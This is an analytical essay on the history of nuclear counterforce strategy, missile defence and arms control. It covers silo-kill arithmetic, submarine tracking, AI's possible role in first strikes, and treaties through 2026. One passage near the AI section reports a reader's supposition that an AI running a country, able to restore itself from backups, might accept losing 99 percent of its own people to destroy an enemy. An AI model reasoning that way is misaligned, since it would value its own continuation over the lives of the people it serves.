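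Jervis answered in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984) that people like Gray were treating nuclear weapons like conventional ones. In a conventional war, an army can protect its country by destroying the other side's army. But winning a nuclear exchange protects neither country if each can still destroy the other's cities afterward. The outcome of a crisis would then depend on resolve, as in Schelling's brinkmanship, and not on who had more warheads.

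Charles Glaser, another political scientist, agreed in *Analyzing Strategic Nuclear Policy* (1990) that the United States could not escape its vulnerability. He thought trying to escape it would make Soviet leaders more afraid of a first strike. He saw some value in limited nuclear options, but these did not require being able to destroy Soviet silos. This is a good answer to Schlesinger, whose case for giving a president choices does not by itself justify a large force of silo-destroying missiles.

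The numbers mostly support Jervis and Glaser. Each additional warhead kills fewer people than the last, so assured destruction takes relatively few warheads, and limiting damage substantially means stopping nearly all of a large attack. Suppose American cities are as vulnerable as the Soviet ones in Enthoven and Smith's table, and the Soviet Union can deliver 1,600 warheads. Destroying half of them would reduce the share of Americans killed from 47 to 39 percent. Reducing it to 15 percent would require the United States to stop 1,500 of them. Feiveson and colleagues calculated that in a crisis neither superpower could destroy more than about half of the other's strategic arsenal.

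Their figures also weaken Nitze's scenario. In 1985 the United States had about 11,300 strategic and intermediate-range warheads, only about 2,100 of them on intercontinental missiles in silos. A perfect attack on the silos would have left most of the submarines and many of the bombers. Its fallout would also have killed a great many Americans, so a Soviet leader could hardly count on the president to hold back.

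Gray still had a point about what to do if deterrence failed. In a country of 240 million, the difference between 47 and 39 percent is about 19 million lives. A president who thought war had become unavoidable would want to save them, even if buying the weapons needed to do that had made war slightly more likely. The central question was how much more likely the weapons made war, and neither side could measure that.

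### Why the idea kept returning

Every president from Kennedy to Reagan wanted some choice between surrender and mass killing, and most also had to reassure allies. Nixon sounded much like Kennedy in 1962 when he asked in 1970 why a president should be left with only "the mass destruction of enemy civilians". These motives explain why new administrations kept ordering more flexible plans, but not why planners in Omaha kept producing massive ones.

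Planning routines explain that better. The officers had to guarantee high levels of damage with whatever weapons they had, and a small attack was harder to coordinate and more likely to leave Soviet weapons intact. Secrecy protected these routines. The Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Strategic Command Force Structure Studies* (2001) notes that very few people in the White House or Congress had ever read the plan.

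The services also tended to favour strategies that suited their weapons. In 1959 the Navy, whose new Polaris missiles were inaccurate but hard to find, argued that the ability to destroy 100 to 200 Soviet population centres was enough. The Air Force, which had bombers and large missiles, wanted counterforce. When the Navy later acquired the Trident D5, a submarine missile accurate enough to destroy silos, it took on counterforce missions too.

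Better technology made counterforce easier, but it can't be the main reason for the revivals. A warhead's effect on a silo depends on its explosive yield to the power of two-thirds, divided by the square of its typical miss distance. The typical miss fell from about 1.1 nautical miles for the first Minuteman to about 0.3 for the second, which helped as much as a fiftyfold increase in yield. However, McNamara gave his Ann Arbor speech before accurate missiles existed, and Carter signed PD-59 six years before the first MX, the missile best suited to it, entered service.

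### Did the theorists matter?

In *Blind Oracles* (2006), the historian Bruce Kuklick argued that strategists mostly supplied justifications for choices politicians made for other reasons. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Kennedy's White House. In an October 1963 note, published by the State Department, Bundy's deputy Carl Kaysen compared three years of McNamara's requests.

| Year of request | Main justification | US missiles proposed | Most urgent Soviet targets expected |
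|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Controlled counterforce | 1,987 | 1,225 |
| 1962 | Damage limitation | 2,163 | 848 |
| 1963 | Assured destruction | 1,972 | 750 |

The justification changed every year, and the expected number of urgent targets fell by more than a third, but the number of missiles hardly changed. Kaysen suspected that McNamara was asking for the fewest missiles the services would accept. He was also unimpressed by the case for 1,200 Minutemen instead of 950, which assumed that six things would go wrong at once. Even if each had a 50 percent chance of going wrong, the chance of all six was one in 64. He expected Enthoven to respond by changing "the rationale of the DOD figures without changing the figures".

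The argument began as a justification, but once McNamara had said how much was enough, other officials could hold him to it. In December 1963, *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* used McNamara's own analysis to question any missiles beyond 950 and proposed changes that would save $571 million in the 1965 budget. The programme eventually stopped at 1,000 missiles.

Defenders of the strategists can also point to particular people. Li argues that Kaufmann shaped policy as a ghost-writer because the seven defence secretaries he served gave him considerable independence, though ghost-writing is clearer evidence of influence on what they said than on what they did. Kuklick's account fits McNamara's missile totals well, but it fits NSDM-242 poorly because of Schlesinger's part in it. Balzer reports that Schlesinger's RAND work directly influenced the Pentagon panel whose findings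 became NSDM-242, and as defence secretary Schlesinger wrote the detailed orders himself.

Nuclear strategy has a mixed record on the policy test for a plateau. Policy followed theory most closely on protecting the force. The United States paid for submarines, silos and alert bombers, which gave each service something it wanted. It did not adopt the small arsenal that believers in assured destruction thought sufficient. Nor did it get the options for controlled, limited attacks that Kaufmann and Schlesinger had recommended, although several presidents ordered them. Getting those options required someone to check the planners' work, and the golden-age strategists had written very little about how a government makes its own armed forces carry out a strategy. Pentagon civilians gained some control over the war plan only in the mid-1980s, and did not review it thoroughly until after the Cold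 War.

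## Have accuracy, sensing and AI reopened the counterforce question?

The case against counterforce in the 1980s rested partly on the limits of the weapons. Since the Cold War ended, missiles have become much more accurate, and the world's nuclear stockpiles have shrunk by about 80 percent, which leaves an attacker far fewer targets. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2017) argue that nuclear forces around the world are becoming easier to find and destroy.

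### The chance of destroying a silo

An attacker's chance of destroying a silo depends mainly on two distances. The lethal radius (LR) is how close a warhead must explode to destroy its target. The circular error probable (CEP) is the median miss, so half of all warheads land within it. If a warhead works properly, its chance of destroying the target is

1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

A warhead has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target when its lethal radius equals its CEP, the typical miss distance, and a 94 percent chance when the lethal radius is twice the CEP. Accuracy matters more than explosive power because halving the typical miss distance helps as much as making the warhead eight times more powerful, as Press (2023) explains in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*.

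The CEP of the Minuteman III, the American land-based missile, has fallen from 183 metres in 1985 to about 120 metres now. Lieber and Press's results imply a lethal radius of about 233 metres against a silo that can withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch, fifteen times as much as Weidlinger's 1950s design. Lieber and Press also assume that one missile in five malfunctions. The formula then gives these results for an attack on 200 silos.

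| | Older missile | Newer missile | Perfectly accurate missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEP | 183 m | 120 m | 0 m |
| Chance that a working warhead destroys a silo | 67% | 93% | 100% |
| Same chance, allowing for malfunctions | 54% | 74% | 80% |
| Silos that survive one warhead each | 92 | 52 | 40 |
| Silos that survive two warheads each | 42 | 13 | 8 |

The last column shows that better accuracy eventually stops helping much, because the remaining silos survive only when the missiles aimed at them malfunction. Lieber and Press think that modern missiles are in fact more than 90 percent reliable. An attacker could also replace missiles that fail soon after launch, since American crews can now retarget other missiles within minutes.

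An attacker could instead aim a third warhead at each silo. During the Cold War this would have added little because of "fratricide", in which one warhead's explosion destroys or deflects the next. Warheads had to arrive at least three to five seconds apart to escape each other's blast, but within six to eight seconds of the first, before a cloud of debris covered the target. The problem arises when a warhead explodes nearby without destroying the silo, which accurate warheads rarely do. In Lieber and Press's model, no silos survive if the best American submarine missile is 90 percent reliable and the attacker uses either a third warhead or quick replacements. In 1985 a submarine missile had only a 9 percent chance of destroying such a silo.

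These calculations assume that warheads fail independently. If there were a 5 percent chance that a single undetected fault would make every warhead miss, the attacker would run a 5 percent risk of facing all 200 missiles, however many warheads it aimed at each silo. Matthew Bunn and Kosta Tsipis argued similarly in Scientific American (1983) that a consistent guidance error could go unnoticed until a war, because nobody had ever fired missiles over the routes they would take in one. The victim might also fire its missiles as soon as it detected the attack, which Lieber and Press acknowledge their model leaves out.

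Lieber and Press's best-known result comes from an earlier paper, "The End of MAD?" (2006), which modelled an American surprise attack on the entire Russian arsenal. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), they call this the hardest case for their argument. They assumed that Russia was at its peacetime level of alert, with most mobile missiles in their garages and few if any submarines at sea. The expected number of surviving Russian weapons was zero, even if American weapons were 20 percent less accurate than assumed or Russian silos 50 percent harder. However, they expected a strike on an alerted Russian force to fail, so Russia could escape most of the danger by sending more of its launchers and submarines out on patrol. *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), a critique on a website about Russian nuclear forces, called nuclear primacy a "notoriously poorly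 defined and elusive goal".

Greater accuracy may also make a president more willing to order a counterforce strike, by reducing the number of civilians it would kill. Lieber and Press compared two attacks on five hypothetical hardened sites in North Korea. Ten 455-kiloton warheads exploding at ground level would kill millions of people across the peninsula, mostly through fallout. Twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs exploding in the air would be just as likely to destroy the sites, but would kill only about as many people as a conventional operation, provided the sites were outside cities.

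### Finding weapons that move

Accuracy is useless against a weapon the attacker cannot find. Most RAND strategists of the 1950s ruled out counterforce because they thought the Soviet Union was too secretive for the United States to locate its bases. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, show they were wrong. American intelligence had questioned more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union after the Second World War, and it combined their reports with German wartime photographs and information from secret flights. Andrew Marshall, one of the few RAND analysts who knew this, complained in 1960 that his colleagues sometimes looked like "babes in the woods" to Air Force audiences. Soviet crews needed six to eight hours just to load their bombers, which Marshall called "sitting ducks". The golden-age strategists had assumed that Soviet planners understood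 vulnerability better than American planners did, and most of them did not learn otherwise because the intelligence was secret.

Long and Green think later analysts made the same mistake about submarines. At a certain depth, sound can travel hundreds of miles through the ocean with little loss, so the US Navy laid networks of underwater microphones to pick up Soviet submarines. The early missiles on those submarines had a short range, so the submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach their firing positions. American submarines waited there and followed them, sometimes for a whole patrol. At least three times in 1970 alone, an American submarine collided with the one it was following.

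The Soviet Union adapted in the 1970s by building submarines with longer-range missiles, so the submarines could stay close to home under the protection of the Soviet fleet. Lieber and Press stress that good countermeasures took more than a decade. That was a long time for a force that many theorists considered invulnerable, but the Soviet Union still had its silos during that time.

The evidence on mobile land missiles is thinner. In 1985 the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme to attack them. Its goal, according to an official history, was to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the force. The United States intercepted radio messages between the vehicles and their headquarters and mapped the few roads that could carry a launcher weighing over 100 tons. Sceptics usually point to the 1991 Gulf War, when American aircraft flew about 1,500 missions against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles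 without one confirmed kill. Long and Green call the comparison misleading because the United States had hardly studied the Scud force beforehand, the Scuds were much smaller, and their crews avoided radio. Attacking a launcher with conventional bombs also requires knowing its location far more precisely than attacking it with a nuclear missile.

Those are good reasons not to generalise from the Scud hunt, but they don't show that hunting Soviet missiles would have worked. Most of the record is still secret, and Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike could have succeeded at any particular time. Even if the programme had met its goal, a quarter or more of the mobile missiles could have survived.

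Lieber and Press again used North Korea as their test case when they tried to measure what newer sensors can do. If the United States and its allies pooled their radar satellites, one would pass within view as often as every 24 minutes. Drones outside North Korean airspace could watch 54 percent of the country's roads, and adding stealthy drones inside it would raise this to 97 percent. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, notes that Lieber and Press say these results do not carry over to countries as big as Russia or China. He adds that their evidence on submarines shows only how vulnerable submarines were in the past. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, object that Lieber and Press give no valid technical basis for thinking that American submarines are becoming easier to find.

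### Does an advantage in counterforce pay?

Lieber and Press think their results explain why the superpowers kept competing after both had secure arsenals. If a force that is safe today may be vulnerable in twenty years, it makes sense to keep building. Brendan Green's *The Revolution That Failed* (2020) supports this with the history of the 1970s. He argues that many American officials doubted that mutual vulnerability would last, and expected their technology to give them an edge in accuracy and submarine hunting. Soviet leaders had doubts too. This makes the arms race look less irrational than Jervis and Waltz thought. But this history doesn't show that either side was close to disarming the other, because a government can reasonably fear a breakthrough that never comes.

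Kroenig went further in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018), using his earlier finding about crises to argue that the United States should seek nuclear superiority. Ellsberg's critical risk shows when superiority might make a country bolder. In the earlier example, country A valued a nuclear war at −900 and would accept a 4 percent risk of one. If better counterforce raises that value to −450, A will accept a 7 percent risk, and at −90 it will accept 21 percent.

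Critics doubt that halving the destruction halves the loss. If a leader thinks losing fifty cities is almost as bad as losing a hundred, the value of war might improve only from −900 to −850, and the risk the leader will accept hardly changes. On this view, superiority helps only when it lets a state almost completely disarm its opponent. That might be possible against North Korea but is much less likely against Russia.

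In "Should the United States Reject MAD?" (2016), Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter asked whether Washington should try to keep its ability to limit damage from a Chinese nuclear attack. They thought China could defeat the effort by adding and protecting missiles, at a cost it could easily afford. They also argued that trying would add little to deterrence and would make Chinese leaders more suspicious and more inclined to fire early in a crisis. Lieber and Press reply that states trying to find and destroy nuclear forces are usually richer than the states they target, and that many countermeasures create new weaknesses. For example, keeping a launcher radio-silent makes it harder to find but also harder for its own government to command.

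### What could AI add?

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib 2025) argues that the effect of AGI on nuclear deterrence matters more than which country builds it first. The winner of an AGI race will not rule the world if deterrence survives, because its rivals can still destroy it. Without deterrence, the world becomes much more dangerous whoever wins. Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether deterrence will survive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had claimed that superintelligent systems could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib answer that nuclear weapons are simple machines, that nobody can hack them directly because they are not on a network, and that seawater limits the sounds any sensor can detect.

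Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed the problem in more detail in an interview with 80,000 Hours. An attacker would have to destroy the other side's weapons, cut off its commanders or shoot down whatever it launched. They doubt that AI will make any of these methods reliable enough for an attacker to risk depending on it. The 2026 essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by the blogger pimpale, makes the longest case for the opposing view. It argues that a country with a large lead in AI could succeed by combining the three methods.

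AI could help find submarines by filtering the noise from thousands of underwater sensors and combining the filtered data with faint magnetic traces and surface wakes. But the ocean is vast and getting noisier, and a defender can play recordings of a submarine as decoys. The attacker also has to find every submarine at the same time, since a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads. If ten are at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding each, its chance of finding them all is 60 percent. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least twenty years. Pimpale responds that an attacker could strike in peacetime, when most submarines are in port.

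AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers, because the United States already collects more images and signals than its analysts can process, and speed matters. Suppose a launcher can travel at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction, and a warhead destroys any launcher within 4 kilometres. If the warheads arrive 30 minutes after the last sighting, the launcher could be anywhere within a 20-kilometre radius, and the attacker needs at least 25 warheads to cover that area. If they arrive after 15 minutes, the minimum falls to about six. AI could shorten the delay by recognising launchers faster, though it can't shorten a missile's flight. The defender can benefit too, because doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the number of warheads needed to destroy it. Dummy launchers and nets over roads are also cheap and don't require advanced AI.

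Winter-Levy considers AI-assisted hacking the most plausible danger to command systems and the hardest to assess. The American system has more than 150 parts, and some countries' command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the captain to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. Russia built a system called Perimeter to retaliate if its leaders were dead. A cyberattack would therefore be more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it. The attacker also can't rehearse against the real network, since the victim might mistake the rehearsal for the start of a war.

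**Missile defences.** Pimpale thinks the plan depends on stopping the few missiles that survive a first strike. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 percent chance of success. Firing four at each incoming warhead gives a 96 percent chance of stopping it, but uses up all 44 after eleven warheads. Pimpale hopes AI could make weapons cheap enough for thousands more interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, estimates that reliably stopping one North Korean missile from orbit would take more than 1,600 interceptors, because most of them would be over the wrong part of the planet at any moment. At that rate, 100,000 could stop about sixty missiles launched together from one place. That is too few to stop Russia's full force, but possibly enough to stop what remained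 after a very successful first strike.

### How fast could an attacker build all this?

Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI could be ready in two to five years. Pimpale expects AI to complete software tasks lasting several days in the early 2030s. That forecast already looks slow, since current models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But building and testing are a bigger constraint than software. Suppose a new defence system normally takes ten years, six for design and four for building and testing. If AI makes design ten times faster, the system still takes 4.6 years, and the other side will probably see the satellites being launched.

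*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that nuclear weapons mainly give a country time to develop its own AI and protect its forces. China could probably use the time well because it has a strong AI industry. Russia might fall steadily behind, and smaller nuclear powers would be in the most danger. The essay's technical argument, that first strikes are too uncertain and defences too expensive, does not by itself support the forecast for Russia. That forecast also assumes that economic decline would weaken Russia politically, as it did the Soviet Union.

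Some ways of protecting a deterrent would be dangerous in themselves. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a frightened government might let more officers order a launch or build automatic systems like Perimeter. It might even threaten to explode a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could stop. Leaders could take any of these steps simply because they believed AI might work as a counterforce weapon, and they could believe that years before anyone knew whether it did.

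### New theory or new inputs?

Most of this debate would have been familiar to Wohlstetter. Finding launchers and hacking command systems reduce the chance of retaliation, p in the condition p × D > G, and missile defences reduce the damage, D. Lieber and Press's claim that a secure force may not stay secure returns to the argument of "The Delicate Balance of Terror", after decades in which many theorists had treated the problem as solved. The golden-age concepts are still a good way to frame the question, but they aren't enough to settle it, because the answer depends on sonar, satellites and software that mostly remain secret or don't exist yet.

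The older models usually compared two forces at a single date, but the speed of change also matters. A country that expects to lose its deterrent within three years may think waiting is riskier than acting now, even if its forces are safe today. But Wohlstetter's point about the risks of waiting and Fearon's commitment problem already cover most of this.

A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* commented that AI systems could restore themselves from backups after a war, so an AI in control of a country might accept losing 99 percent of its own side to destroy the enemy. The author replied that a human government might also care less about its civilians once machines did their work. D could be small for such an opponent even if every retaliatory missile reached its target. The golden-age strategists argued about how many cities it took to deter an attack, but they could assume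 that the other side's leaders needed their cities.

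## Why do the same arms control disputes keep returning?

By 1961 Schelling and Halperin had explained how enemies could gain by limiting their weapons together. Governments had already been arguing for fifteen years about how to limit them, and they still disagree on many of the same points, such as what inspectors may see and whether a country should defend itself against missiles.

### Inspection first or abolition first?

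In January 1946 a State Department committee asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. One was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, the consultants concluded that a ban that relied only on inspection would fail. Making fuel for power and explosive for bombs involves mostly the same steps, so inspectors would have to watch all of them. A single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. They would also have to recognise production methods they had never heard of, and the consultants doubted that good scientists would take such dreary work.

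The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that an international authority run dangerous nuclear activities itself, starting with uranium mining. Inspectors would not have to judge what a plant was for, because any dangerous plant outside the authority's control would be a violation.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this to the United Nations that June. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) added punishments that no great power could veto, because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within a year. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a proposal to ban the bomb first, discuss enforcement afterwards, and keep the veto. A UN commission adopted the American plan by ten votes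 to none, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan never took effect.

Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory while only the United States had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb, which it was. Better drafting might not have helped. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. (The episode also interests people who study the control of other technologies, such as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*.)

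### The quarrel of 1969

In March 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, proposed Safeguard, a system of anti-ballistic missiles at a dozen sites. Four former presidential science advisers opposed it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971). Donald Brennan, a mathematician and strategist, favoured missile defence. He estimated that a system costing $10–20 billion could cut American casualties in a nuclear war from 80–120 million to 20–40 million, the Harvard Crimson reported.

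Wohlstetter also supported Safeguard, mainly as a way to protect the Minuteman missiles. George Rathjens, a former government weapons adviser then at MIT, testified that a quarter of the Minutemen would survive even the worst Soviet attack the Pentagon was predicting. Wohlstetter calculated that only about 5 percent would. They disagreed about the power of Soviet warheads, the strength of American silos, and whether the Soviet Union could replace missiles that failed at launch.

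Invented figures show how assumptions like these can produce such a large gap. Suppose the Soviet Union fires 1,500 warheads at 1,000 silos, and one in five fails at launch. The table shows how many silos survive.

| Chance that a working warhead destroys its silo | No replacement of failures | Replacement of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 245 | 168 |
| 95% | 149 | 41 |

Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America to examine the experts' conduct. Its report filled the September 1971 issue of the society's journal. The report called some of the critics' testimony "inappropriate, misleading, or factually in error", according to The Harvard Crimson's *ABM Critics Defend Senate Presentation* (1971). Rathjens and two colleagues called the report an outrage in a 26-page reply, and five of the society's twelve council members also objected to the report.

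The Pentagon's use of experts was open to criticism too. *Invoking the Experts*, a chapter of Primack and von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent* (1974), quotes the Pentagon's research director as saying that an expert panel had found Safeguard's equipment adequate for its job. Sidney Drell, a physicist on the panel, complained that the director was crediting the panel with recommendations it had never made.

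The society could check the arithmetic in the dispute, but it could not tell how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, or whether fifty surviving Minutemen, together with the submarines, would be enough to deter an attack. The number of missiles became clear within a few years, when the Soviet Union stopped at about 300 of the heavy missiles that worried Wohlstetter, fewer than the Pentagon had predicted. The question about deterrence was part of an older disagreement over how large a force is enough.

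### The cost-exchange argument

Critics of missile defence have relied heavily on the cost-exchange ratio, which is the defender's cost of offsetting one more attacking warhead divided by the attacker's cost of adding it. If the ratio is above one, an attacker that can match the defender's spending can always overwhelm the defence.

Suppose an extra warhead costs $30 million and an interceptor that works 70 percent of the time costs $15 million. Two interceptors would have a 91 percent chance of stopping the warhead. The attacker can add four decoys for $1 million each.

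| Case | Attacker spends | Interceptors needed | Defender spends | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys | $30m | 2 | $30m | 1.0 |
| Defender recognises no decoys | $34m | 10 | $150m | 4.4 |
| Defender recognises three of the four | $34m | 4 | $60m | 1.8 |
| Recognises none, but interceptors cost $3m | $34m | 10 | $30m | 0.9 |

Whether missile defense is worth building depends mostly on how well it handles decoys and on the price of an interceptor. Tests against the decoys the Soviet Union planned to use could have settled the first question, but those decoys were secret, and success against American imitations left room for doubt. Reliable figures for Soviet costs would also have helped.

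Even knowing the ratio would not have settled whether to build a defence. A ratio of three is ruinous against an equally rich opponent but may be acceptable against North Korea. It also matters whether the opponent responds at all. McNamara's 1965 estimates showed how much of the benefit of a defence would disappear if the Soviet Union responded.

### From the ABM Treaty to Golden Dome

Safeguard's first phase survived a 50–50 Senate vote in August 1969 only because the vice president broke the tie. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) explains how that vote led to a treaty. It distinguishes three purposes that people have for arms control: disarmament, stability, and military advantage over a dangerous rival. Laird, the defence secretary, wanted military advantage and thought American technology would produce the better defence. But once he saw that Congress would not pay for twelve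 sites, he wanted a treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to the few that Congress would allow. Officials who thought all missile defences dangerous also wanted strict limits, so both groups supported the same proposal.

When Congress seemed willing to fund more missile defence sites, Laird's department demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. The Soviet Union refused, and the ABM Treaty of 1972 allowed each country two sites, later reduced to one. Officials who wanted an advantage got terms that allowed research and some testing and let either side withdraw. They saw the treaty as a way to hold back Soviet defences until American technology and politics were ready.

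In 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defences, including lasers and weapons in space. Two years later Nitze, by then Reagan's arms control adviser, said the United States should deploy such defences only if they could survive an attack and cost less to expand than the missiles needed to defeat them. The second condition made the cost-exchange ratio an official test. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society estimated that finding out whether beam weapons could work would take at least ten more years of research. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was still in force when Reagan left office.

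By the late 1990s supporters of missile defence thought the technology was ready, and the small arsenals of states such as North Korea gave them a new reason to want it. Russia refused to amend the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, so George W. Bush withdrew from it in June 2002. The next day Russia abandoned START II, an agreement that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Both countries still went on cutting their deployed strategic warheads for another fifteen years. In 2018 Vladimir Putin unveiled weapons designed to evade missile defences, including a nuclear-powered torpedo, and blamed the American withdrawal. The critics had been right that Russia would react, but it reacted late and mainly with new kinds of weapons rather than larger numbers.

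In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered a missile defence against attacks by Russia and China as well as smaller powers. He later named it Golden Dome and said it would cost $175 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that space-based interceptors able to stop just one or two North Korean missiles would cost $161–542 billion over twenty years. Cheaper launches had cut that estimate by roughly a third. But *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that a defence needs 1,600 orbiting interceptors per missile. Even if each interceptor cost only $2 million, stopping one more missile from the same place would cost $3.2 billion, far more than the missile itself.

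### What should a treaty count?

The agreements on offensive weapons had a different problem. Negotiators could limit only what they could check. Suppose a country has 100 missiles, each tested with ten warheads but carrying four, and 20 bombers with 16 bombs each. It has 720 weapons ready for use, but no treaty's counting rules would have produced that total.

| Agreement | What it counted | Total |
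|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Missile launchers | 100 |
| SALT II (1979, never in force) | Missile launchers and bombers | 120 |
| START I (1991) | An agreed number of warheads for each type of missile, and one for each bomber carrying only bombs | 1,020 |
| New START (2010) | Warheads actually on missiles, and one for each bomber | 420 |

Satellite photographs showed how many silos a country had, but not how many warheads each missile carried. SALT I therefore left the United States free to put more warheads on each missile. START I counted each type of missile as carrying an agreed number of warheads. By 2010 the United States and Russia trusted their procedures enough to let inspectors choose a missile at a base and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design.

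New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 warheads each under its counting rules. Russia stopped taking part in the treaty's inspections and data exchanges in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), Russia had offered to keep the main limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China.

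By late September formal US-Russia talks had still not begun, and a Kremlin spokesman expected them to take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). One analyst said China had avoided committing to three-way negotiations that it considers unfair (quoted in Cole, 2026, *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit*).

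### Secrets, purposes and politics

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) blames a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal secrets that would help the other side in a war.

A simplified example shows how this can prevent a deal. Suppose a country gains 30 if it cheats undetected and loses 70 if the other side finds out. The chance of detection must then be at least 30 percent to deter cheating. Satellites alone provide 20 percent, and each yearly inspection adds five percentage points, so the deal needs two inspections. If each inspection reveals secrets worth 4 to the other side, and the inspected country can tolerate revealing secrets worth 10 in total, the deal works. If each reveals secrets worth 6, the country will accept only one inspection, and the deal fails. If better satellites raise the chance of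 detection to 35 percent, the two sides need no inspections.

The history of SALT fits this well. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman argue that a similar agreement succeeded in 1972 because satellites had improved. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had to cover mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss. The United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors roaming its own factories. The final treaty provided for narrower inspections, and a sensor at one Soviet factory could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

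But between the two rounds, Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals were using secrecy mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The secrets were much the same, but Mikhail Gorbachev's government judged them differently, so in this case the effect of the trade-off is hard to separate from the effect of the change of leadership. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives domestic politics more weight and argues that uncertainty about a rival's politics can make an agreement possible.

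The trade-off explains much less about missile defence. ABM sites need large radars that satellites can see, and the United States left the ABM Treaty because it wanted to build defences, not because it could not check on Russia. Maurer's account works better here, and it also explains why signing the treaty did not end the argument, since some of its American supporters had always expected to leave it. Coe and Vaynman object that even people who want superiority should prefer to get it by agreement, which is cheaper. But the other side has little reason to sign an agreement that makes it inferior, as Laird's department found when it asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. Most treaties also serve several purposes, so Maurer's account is better at explaining why a treaty lasted than at predicting whether governments will sign one.

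Changes in technology and government help explain when disputes return. Improved satellites made SALT possible, and cheap launches revived interest in weapons in space. China's build-up gave Washington a reason to reject limits that covered only Russia. The transparency problem was not the main obstacle in 2026, since Moscow was offering to keep those limits without restoring inspections.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) argues that arms control is misguided because America's rivals want to overturn the existing order and so have no interest in stability as Washington defines it. That may be true of some negotiations, but hostility alone evidently does not rule out an agreement, since the superpowers signed the ABM Treaty during the Vietnam War, while the Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam.

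Negotiators learned more about verification than about anything else. In 1946 experts saw no way to make inspection work without international ownership of the dangerous nuclear plants. By 2010 inspectors were counting warheads without learning how they were built. Engineers and diplomats developed most verification methods after the golden age, while solving particular problems, and any government that wants these methods can still use them.

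The debate over missile defence produced better calculations and better interceptors, but the arguments on the main question have mostly stayed the same. Participants still lack good evidence about decoys and about how an opponent will respond. They also disagree about whether an opponent's ability to retaliate is a danger to remove or a condition of peace, and interceptor tests can't settle that disagreement.

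## Did institutions or exhausted ideas slow American nuclear strategy after 1965?

Missing evidence explains why the same arms control disputes kept returning, but not why strategists had so few new ideas about them. One reason may be institutional, since the strategists scattered, RAND changed, and the Vietnam War turned universities against the subject. The other possible reason is that strategists had already solved the problems they knew how to solve, which is roughly what Walt meant by a dead end.

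The field's revival in the later 1970s provides a rough test of the two explanations. If the field had slowed only because it lacked people, money and data, new core concepts should have returned once it regained those resources. If it had run out of ideas, the revival would have produced more research but few new concepts.

### RAND loses its strategists

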